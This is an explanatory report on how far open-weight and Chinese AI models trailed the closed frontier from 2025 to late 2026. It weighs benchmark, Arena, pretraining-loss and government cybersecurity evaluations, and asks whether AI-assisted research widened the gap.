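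The public evidence for the estimate is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which also covers models it has not released. Those scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the same data give 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. That figure may be more relevant to lags, because a follower trails the best model from any company, and Anthropic's scores could have risen faster partly because it was catching up with its American rivals.

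Anthropic's own estimates had been rising towards the same figure. In August, it said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models Anthropic had by 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

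METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the cause, but thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes that followers could use what it has learned.

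The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread begun in 2024), suggests that AI assistance need not have caused the acceleration in ECI scores. On this view, the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first, and Anthropic's scores show no such break that year. Anthropic's scores accelerated by about the same amount in late 2025, perhaps because large-scale reinforcement learning reached the company a year later, so each company would have sped up once.

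That fits the public scores well, and it fits METR's view that something besides AI was a factor in late 2025. It explains less well why the fast pace lasted through 2026. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), concedes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump from Mythos with no other change, but he thinks the internal models rule this out.

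### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Benchmarks measure a model after all its stages of training. In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of the first stage alone. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI companies should use this measure to compare their models, and admits that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

The measure is pretraining loss, which OpenAI also calls log-perplexity. It records how badly a model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in text that it has not seen. For each token in the test text, one looks up the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

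loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

If a model gives three right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80%, the three terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.77. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. The quantity e^(−loss), here 46%, is the probability the model typically gives to the right token.

OpenAI tests its models on a fixed set of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they typically gave the actual next piece of code probabilities of 37% and 40%. A recent model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's record, leaving out a model that OpenAI labels only as internal. The loss fell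 by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A year at the old rate would take a model from 40% to 41%, while a year at the new rate would take it to 47%.

The factor of seven is high in large part because progress in the earlier period was slow. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08, which would take more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. OpenAI's loss probably moved very little between GPT-4 and the end of 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that publicly known events explain most of the jump, but offers this as the default explanation, not a certainty. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research arriving at once. After that, OpenAI had spare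 computing power and could train larger models in quick succession. Ordinary human research would produce the same bend in the curve if its results accumulated and were then released together.

The timing supports this account, at least for the start of the bend. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI would have settled Spud's design around the end of 2025. Output in the Codex data jumped only after that. AI assistance could still have helped with later models, which are also on the steep line.

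Other causes could have contributed. Loss on code falls if a company puts more code in its training data, and *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions the share of code among the unglamorous choices that still bring gains. More computation also lowers the loss, but each additional tenfold increase usually lowers it by less, so steady growth in computation should have made the curve flatten. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks that more efficient use of computation accounts for a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. AI assistance would be expected to produce such efficiency gains, but human researchers produced them for years without it.

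Loss also leaves out the later stages of training, a point Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In 2026, by contrast, OpenAI's loss has shown a sharp break in trend, but the ECI has not. To explain this mismatch, METR offered the hypothesis in a research note of 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Lags are measured between finished models, so a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss does not imply anything like a sevenfold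 change in how fast the frontier moves away from its followers.

### When the lag could first respond

Much less is known about AI assistance at the Chinese and open-weight developers, because the detailed figures above all concern OpenAI and Anthropic. The followers do have assistants of some kind, since anyone can download the best open-weight models and run them as coding agents. Coding agents had spread well beyond the laboratories by early 2026, when METR put Claude Code's share of all commits (saved code changes) on GitHub at about 4%. A laboratory that relied entirely on open-weight models would have an assistant about as good as the frontier companies had some months earlier. It should get much the same speed-up with a delay, unless it lacks the computing power to run as many agents and experiments.

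Even if the followers got no speed-up at all, the lag would not respond immediately. Suppose a follower is five months behind and the frontier doubles its speed on 1 October. For the next five months the follower is still reaching levels that the frontier passed before October, at the old speed, so the lag stays at five months. From March it starts on the levels that the frontier passed at double speed, and the lag grows by half a month every month. For a frontier that speeds up by a factor s, the growth is

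months of extra lag per month = 1 − 1/s

With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the result is 0.29. The gap in score starts to widen on the first day, without that delay.

The acceleration at Anthropic began in October 2025, so a five-month lag could show an effect in about March 2026 at the earliest, or a four-month lag in February. The effect may have come later, because METR thinks other factors were important in late 2025. The Codex data suggest that engineers' output took off in the first quarter of 2026. If that work went into large training runs of three to four months, the resulting models came out around the middle of the year, and the lag would not change until the end of the year. Improvements to the later stages of training can reach users faster (DeepSeek released R1 less than four weeks after V3), so the lag could also change in the summer.

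If the frontier's speed doubled on the earliest date, a five-month lag would have grown to more than nine months by December 2026. With the latest date, the lag would hardly have changed, and any growth would be smaller than the differences between measurement methods. Any widening of the lag before February 2026 must have had some other cause.

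## February 2025 to May 2026: signs of a widening lag

By most measures, open-weight and Chinese models were further behind the frontier in spring 2026 than when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Estimates of the lag ranged from about two to ten months, depending mainly on the tests used. Much of this increase came in the second half of 2025, too early for AI assistance to have caused it.

### Epoch's averages and the models behind them

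In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had an average lag of three months and an average gap of 7 points. In May 2026, its researchers Luke Emberson and Jack Edwards put the averages at four months and 8 points, and Epoch AI described the gap in its newsletter as slightly wider than in October.

The increase is smaller than the uncertainty in the October figures. Before rounding, the October lag was 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, and the interval for the gap ran from 0 to 14 points. The two averages also differ in period and method. October's went back to January 2023, so it included both the 14 months it took to match GPT-4 and the weeks after R1, whereas May's covered only five months. In October, Epoch AI averaged the time open-weight models took to reach each score level after a closed model had, but in May it averaged the running lag over days.

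The scores in Epoch AI's May table allow lags to be compared under a single rule. After R1, each model below in turn had the highest open-weight score, and its lag is measured from the release of the first closed model with a higher score.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI score | First closed model with a higher score | Lag at release | Gap on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated version) | May 2025 | 142.2 | o1 | 5.3 months | 5.1 points |
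| Qwen3-235B (reasoning version) | July 2025 | 145.8 | o3 | 3.3 months | 1.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 146.5 | o3 | 7.5 months | 7.0 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 months | 6.0 points |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 149.9 | GPT-5 | 8.0 months | 7.8 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 months | 6.1 points |

R1's lag of about one month now looks like an exception, since none of its successors had a lag under three months. The successors' lags varied without much of a trend. The first three average 5.4 months and the last three 6.2, but a tiny change in one score can move a single lag by more than that difference. GLM-5.1, for example, scored 0.06 points below GPT-5, and a score just above GPT-5's would have cut its lag by months.

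The gap changed more clearly, from 1.6 points in late July 2025 to 7.0 points on 1 December. The July figure is uncertain because the interval for Qwen3 is more than ten points wide. Over those four months the best open-weight score rose by only 0.7 points, while GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro raised the best closed score by 6. From December to late April the open-weight models gained 5.1 points and the closed models gained 5.9, even with GPT-5.5 Pro included. On this index, the open-weight models fell behind mostly between August and November 2025 and roughly kept pace afterwards.

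### Votes on the Arena

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, finds a similar turn in ratings from the Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between the answers of competing models. In August 2024 the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 7 rating points, or 0.5%. By March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, at 1,503, led GLM-5, at 1,454, by 49 points. The survey gives this lead as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another, apparently because it divides by a different model's rating each time.

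American models' lead over Chinese models also grew. In February 2025, R1 trailed o1 by 5 points. In March 2026, the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, trailed Opus 4.6 by 39 points, or 2.7%.

Percentages of a rating mean very little, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model would shrink all the percentages without changing a single vote. Under the usual Elo convention, a lead of d points translates into an expected share of the votes:

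share of votes = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A 7-point lead gives the better model 51% of the votes, and a 49-point lead gives it 57%. In May 2023, GPT-4 led the open-weight model Vicuna-13B by 174 points, which gave GPT-4 73% of the votes.

R1 was an open-weight model, so in February 2025 closed models led open-weight ones by the same 5 points. All of the increase to 49 came after R1. Stanford HAI describes the American lead over China as "effectively closed" and the lead of closed over open-weight models as "reopened", although the two leads are similar in size. Both were far smaller than in 2023 but larger than when R1 was released.

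The Arena is an imprecise measure of the lag between models, and its ratings don't express that lag in months. When two models both answer an ordinary question well, votes split almost evenly, even if one model is much better at hard tasks. Stanford HAI also cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues (2025), who argue that companies can improve their standing by privately testing variants of a model and by training on Arena data.

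### Public and held-out tests

Open-weight models look much closer to the frontier on public benchmarks, whose questions anyone can read, than on private ones. In late May 2026, Håvard Tveit Ihle (2026), who runs the WeirdML coding test, found them 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. These figures come from the same 17-benchmark study that placed the smallest lag around the release of R1.

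Ihle sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually at every 5% of the score. For each threshold, he measures the time between the first closed model to cross it and the first open-weight model to do so, and he dates this lag to the open-weight model's release. Suppose closed models first reach 40% on a test in March, 45% in June and 50% in September, and in December a new open-weight model raises the best open-weight score from 35% to 52%. This gives three data points for December, of nine, six and three months.

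These waits average six months, even though the newcomer is only about three months behind the closed model it has just matched. Ihle's method therefore produces longer lags than measuring at release would. One of his data points puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind, and he explained to a puzzled reader that the model was closer than that but had ended a ten-month wait. He counts only completed waits to compare recent lags fairly with older ones, so his method leaves out any lead that no open-weight model has yet matched.

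The lag grew after R1 on both the private and the public benchmarks. The two sets share no tests, so this agreement is decent evidence that the growth is real. The size of the lag on the private benchmarks is less certain, because several things could inflate it. To keep private questions from the developer, testers often send them to an outside company that hosts the open-weight model, and a careless host can make the model perform worse. Most benchmarks also test more closed models than open-weight ones, which gives closed models more chances to cross a threshold early by luck.

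The better results on public tests can arise without cheating. Questions and answers on the internet can end up in the training data by accident. A developer can also build practice tasks that closely resemble a well-known test, which SemiAnalysis describes as an easy way to raise a score. In April 2026, Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects presumed that the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the American ones do, because they want to appear always close behind the best closed models, but called it naive to attribute their success to that alone. It gave WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the ARC-AGI puzzles, as examples of tests on which open-weight models were still very far behind.

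How far the updated R1 of May 2025 lagged depended on the test. On SemiAnalysis's selection of tests from the period, it closed the lead OpenAI had opened with o1-preview eight and a half months earlier. On WeirdML, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, it did not catch up with o1-preview, and neither did Qwen3, Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5, which only roughly matched DeepSeek. Eleven months after o1-preview's release, no open-weight model had matched it on that test.

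### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI evaluated Chinese models three times in this period. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, published the first results in September 2025 as *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three, trailed the best American model on almost every test. The gap was largest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

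In November CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and judged it the most capable Chinese model when it was released, but only a modest improvement on V3.1.

Neither evaluation gives a lag in months, but the scores for Kimi K2 Thinking, released on 6 November 2025, put limits on one. On all three tests of cybersecurity and software engineering, it scored below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which was then 168 days old, so in this kind of work it was at least five and a half months behind. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real bugs from public software projects, it solved 56% of the tasks and Opus 4 solved 67%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it showed no lag, scoring 93%, slightly ahead of every American model in the comparison, including GPT-5 at 92%.

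### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026. Within about a week, several estimates of its lag had appeared, and they differed by a factor of four.

DeepSeek's own estimate was in the middle, at "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, based this on standard reasoning tests, where V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro but fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models it beat were then four to five months old, and the ones it fell short of were about two months old. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro approached the level of Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

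On the benchmarks that DeepSeek had selected and published, CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implies a lag of about two months, shorter than DeepSeek's own estimate of three to six. On CAISI's own suite, the model performed like GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier. *DeepSeek V4*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, has no measurement of its own but says the lag feels longer than DeepSeek's estimate. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index, the smallest lag in that page's series.

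| Basis of the estimate | Lag of V4 Pro at release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published benchmarks, as CAISI read them | about 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI's suite | about 8 months |

CAISI's individual scores explain most of the disagreement. Opus 4.6 is the useful comparison because it came out on 5 February, so a model that equaled it would have been less than three months behind.

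| Domain | Test | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held out) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
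| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 94% | 99% |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests, came within five points on two more, and trailed by 14 to 17 points on the other three. Those three carry half of the total weight, because CAISI weights its five domains equally and two of those tests are the only ones in their domains, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning. The three mathematics tests, all of which V4 Pro won, together carry a fifth. Someone who tested mostly mathematics and science could in good faith estimate a lag of two or three months.

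Two of the three bad results are on the held-out tests. PortBench, a held-out test that CAISI built, requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. It covers the same domain as SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks are public. V4 Pro was 5 points behind Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Verified and 16 behind on PortBench, roughly the pattern Ihle found across 17 benchmarks.

Exposure to the questions cannot explain the whole gap, though. CAISI took the 285 hard challenges in its cybersecurity test from an existing training platform at Arizona State University and does not list the test as held-out, yet V4 Pro trailed by 14 points. Chinese models had already done badly on cybersecurity in CAISI's two earlier evaluations. They seem to be weaker at this kind of work, so the eight-month lag also reflects CAISI's decision to give cybersecurity as much weight as mathematics.

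One objection is that outsiders could not check PortBench, because CAISI had not published it when it used it and had only promised a description. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, a news report on the evaluation, adds that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The suspicion has some basis, since in the September announcement the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, declared that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind".

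CAISI replies that it fixed its overall suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This answers the charge that it dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it does not fully answer a charge about the choice of domains, because by April 2026 CAISI knew where DeepSeek's models were weakest. The ARC-AGI-2 result is easier to trust in this respect, since an independent foundation wrote those puzzles. CAISI also ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, to check that a faulty setup was not holding the model back.

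Statistical error matters much less than any of this. CAISI gives V4 Pro a score of 800, plus or minus 28. If V4 Pro was about as strong as GPT-5, the frontier rose 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. An error of 28 points would then change the estimated lag by about two weeks, while the choice of tests changes it by six months.

CAISI puts the lag at "about 8 months" and writes that the American frontier "tends to lead" the Chinese one by roughly that much, which if anything describes a stable lead. Its text does not claim that the lag was growing. That claim comes from press readings of its chart, such as The Decoder's, which reported that Chinese models were losing ground. The same article set the chart beside the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap in score stayed fairly steady.

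On that index, the lag shrank from nearly ten months at DeepSeek-V3 to between two and three and a half months, which fits a steady gap in score if the frontier was speeding up. But on Ihle's public benchmarks the lag grew over the same period, so the direction of the trend depends on which tests are chosen as well as on whether they are public.

### Whether AI assistance was widening the lead

Soon after V4 Pro came out, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026). He accepted DeepSeek's estimate of a three-to-six-month lag as broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months, but added that the gap "may also be widening" because American companies use AI to speed up the development of their next models. As evidence he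 cited two models from April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which both improved significantly on their predecessors.

The timing of the widening does not fit this explanation well. On the ECI, the gap widened between August and November 2025, but AI assistance could not have started to lengthen the lag before February 2026. From December to April, the open-weight models gained almost as many points as the closed ones. The frontier did not speed up either. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro it rose by 9.4 points in eight and a half months, or about 13 points a year, slightly below the trend since the first reasoning models.

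SemiAnalysis found that open-weight models were catching up faster than before. On its agent tests, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, whereas DeepSeek had needed 8.5 months to close o1-preview's lead. That comparison slightly understates the followers' lag, because OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released less than three weeks after Opus 4.5, scored higher on the same tests, and Kimi K2.6 did not match it.

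None of this refutes McGuire, because an effect of the size he had in mind would be hard to see by May. If the frontier as a whole had sped up 1.4-fold, as METR estimated, the lag would grow by about 0.3 months per month. That is little more than one month between February and the end of May, even if AI assistance caused all of the acceleration. Epoch AI's average for the same period changes by two months if Epoch uses a stricter rule for catching up.

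How far GPT-5.5 moved the frontier again depends on the test. On the ECI, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, a normal gain of 1.6 points over GPT-5.4 Pro from seven weeks earlier. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 was 261 points above Opus 4.6, so its odds of solving a given task were more than four times as high. The largest gains were in cybersecurity, from 46% to 71%, and on the held-out PortBench, from 60% to 78%. CAISI's published table has no score for GPT-5.4, which may already have made part of these gains. Coding is a natural place to look for any effect of AI assistance, but a company that trained harder on coding would get the same result.

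Epoch AI scores only models with enough public results, so a strong model with restricted access, such as Mythos Preview, can advance the real frontier without advancing the measured one. SemiAnalysis estimates that if Mythos finished training in mid-February, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Fable, its public counterpart. During those months, following models compared only with public models would look closer to the frontier than they were.

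The same date weakens Mythos as evidence for McGuire's explanation. A large training run takes three to four months, so one that ended in mid-February would have begun around October or November 2025, and Anthropic would have settled most of the design before that. At that time the engineers on OpenAI's Codex team were still getting no more done per day than in the summer. If AI assistance lengthened the lag, it would have done so mainly through models that began training in 2026, most of which came out after May.

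## June to December 2026: shorter lags on some tests, longer on others

Most models that began training in 2026 came out after May, so the measurements from June onward are the first in which AI assistance could have lengthened the lag noticeably. In most of these measurements, the best open-weight models were two to seven months behind the closed frontier. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had raised that frontier sharply in cybersecurity and coding in April, which made it harder for the followers to reach.

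### GLM-5.2: three months behind or seven

Zhipu AI, a Beijing company that calls itself Z.ai abroad, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model could match models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work. Z.ai made a slightly more modest claim, placing GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding tests.

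In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That is a lag of six months, compared with the eight months CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April.

| Domain | Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
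| Cybersecurity | ExploitBench | 21% | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | 48% | 71% | 66% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (held out) | 42% | 61% | 78% | 80% |
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Verified | 75% | 87% | 81% | 90% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 75% | 80% | 79% | 83% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA Diamond | 91% | 91% | 96% | 93% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
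| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 97% | 96% | 98% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 98% | 96% | 99% | 95% |

The mathematics tests can no longer separate these four models. The tests contain 30, 55 and 58 problems, and the models' scores differ by at most about two problems on each. GLM-5.2 used a prompt that Z.ai recommends, and its mathematics scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.6 on both coding tests, and by much more on the held-out one. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it came within 4 points of the score CAISI had recorded for Opus 4.6 in April. On the held-out PortBench, it was 18 points behind Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro, which had scored 44%. Judging by this one held-out test, the best open-weight models made no progress in coding between April and June.

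Poor hosting is unlikely to explain GLM-5.2's weak results in CAISI's tests. CAISI ran the model on its own servers, in the compressed version that Z.ai seems to serve to customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. But CAISI also limited how much text a model could process on each task, which it says is partly why its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other testers'. Those limits could make a model that needs a lot of text to finish a task look weaker than it does in daily use.

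The fall from eight months to six is also less certain than it looks, because CAISI changed its tests in between. The overall scale in July used 15 benchmarks, made up of the nine in the table and six older ones. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2, the held-out puzzle test on which V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 17 points, and added ExploitBench, a public cybersecurity test. GLM-5.2 did badly on ExploitBench too, so it is hard to say whether the change raised or lowered the estimated lag, but it could easily account for the two-month difference.

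### The British cybersecurity tests

In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first figures on the lag in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025.

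The institute used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, with five attempts at each. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company's network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in cybersecurity even when it was new. V4 Pro's lag on this task was therefore more than seven months, and the headline range of 4 to 7 months fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro. AISI treats the long tasks as weaker evidence because it has few of them and a model can stall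 for lack of either cybersecurity skill or persistence.

The comparison with 2025 is fairly good evidence for the short tasks. AISI used only 70 of the 96 so that it could compare the new results with old ones. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, which would, if anything, make the lag look too long. So in this one domain the lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, when AI assistance should have begun to lengthen it.

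But GLM-5.2 had caught up with models from November and February, which came out before the big jump in April. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

GLM-5.2 is probably the most thoroughly measured follower of 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* places it level with GPT-5.4 on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 on SemiAnalysis's mix of agent tests six months after GPT-5.2 was released.

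| Tests | Closed model at the same level | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| British short cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| American government suite, cybersecurity only | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| American government suite, all domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mix of four agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| British simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

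The two government institutes ran different cybersecurity tests and both identified the same closed model as the match, which makes the four-month lag on short tasks more believable. The lag was longest on the longest task. This fits the common complaint that open-weight models answer well but get off track in jobs that take many hours, though a single network simulation is weak evidence for it.

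### Kimi K3

On 16 July, a month after GLM-5.2's release, Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. In the South China Morning Post article *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, Shen (2026) wrote that analysts thought the model could narrow the gap with the United States within "weeks".

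On SemiAnalysis's agent tests, which cover software engineering, online research and office work, Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, then about five weeks old. SemiAnalysis still kept using Fable for its own daily work, explaining that Anthropic has built better products around its model and that benchmarks, especially public ones, are an imperfect guide to real work.

The two government institutes tested Kimi K3 together and published their results a week after the launch. UK AISI and CAISI, in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it better than GLM-5.2 but "significantly below" the latest frontier models:

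| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | not given as one figure |
| ExploitBench, tasks completed to the highest level | not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The institutes did not convert these score gaps into months, but the scores do set a minimum for the lag. GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's earlier report, compared with 32% for Kimi K3. The two runs are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 got 21% in one and 24% in the other, but the 9-point difference between GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 is three times as large. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April, 84 days before Kimi K3, so Kimi K3 was at least 84 days behind on this test. A lag of three months is possible even with a very wide score gap if the leading models have just improved sharply.

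This was a preliminary test on a small set of tasks, and Kimi K3's overall cybersecurity score comes from ExploitBench alone. The test is still better evidence about cybersecurity than the coding rankings, though it is worse evidence about everything else. Distillation from American models may partly explain why the lag varies between tests.

SemiAnalysis sees the whole history as a cycle. A leading company finds a new way to improve models and pulls ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. By its count, each cycle took half as long as the one before. That result depends on starting the latest cycle at Opus 4.5. If the cycle starts at GPT-5.2, which scored higher, the time open-weight developers needed to catch up fell by less than a third, from 8.5 months to 6.

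### GLM-5.3 and the jump of April

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 in mid-August, and whether it lagged depended on the test. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a public cybersecurity test, but did worse than Western models on other security and coding tests.

Epoch AI combines many cybersecurity tests into one score, using the same method as the general ECI. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model by that score, level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

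The lag at launch depends on the date from which those months are counted. Counting back from the launch in mid-August gives January or February, which would make GLM-5.3 about equal to Opus 4.6. Both government institutes had already put GLM-5.2 at that level. Counting back from 16 October, when Epoch AI published the figure, gives mid-March or mid-April, about when Mythos Preview appeared. The second reading seems more likely, since GLM-5.3 was presumably an improvement on GLM-5.2. In that case GLM-5.3 was four or five months behind at launch, and the other two months passed between launch and publication.

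Anthropic's own comparison supports this. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months before, and found strong capabilities of the same kind in both. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and was arguing that the release was dangerous, so its judgement should be discounted somewhat. But a company defending its lead has little reason to exaggerate how quickly a rival caught up. AISI did not know whether open-weight models could repeat the April jump. In cybersecurity, they seem to have done so in roughly four to seven months.

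Epoch AI found a similar lag in a different skill. Its furniture-assembly test, published in September, uses 60 photographs from three IKEA builds to check how well a model reasons about what it sees. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. At that average rate, a seven-month lag would mean a gap of about 36 points. The test is tiny, but it is new and unusual enough that developers are unlikely to have trained for it, which makes it similar to a held-out test. The lag it shows is as long as any in the table for GLM-5.2.

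Chinese open-weight models were four months behind overall and further behind on some benchmarks, according to a Mozilla report that Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

The lags measured in September and October 2026 were about seven months at most, and in cybersecurity the best open-weight models were closer to the frontier than those of 2025 had been. If AI assistance had doubled the frontier's rate of progress in October 2025 and the followers had not sped up, a five-month lag would have grown to seven months by July 2026 and to eight and a half by October. So either the frontier sped up by less than that, or the followers sped up too.

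### Release-day lags on one index

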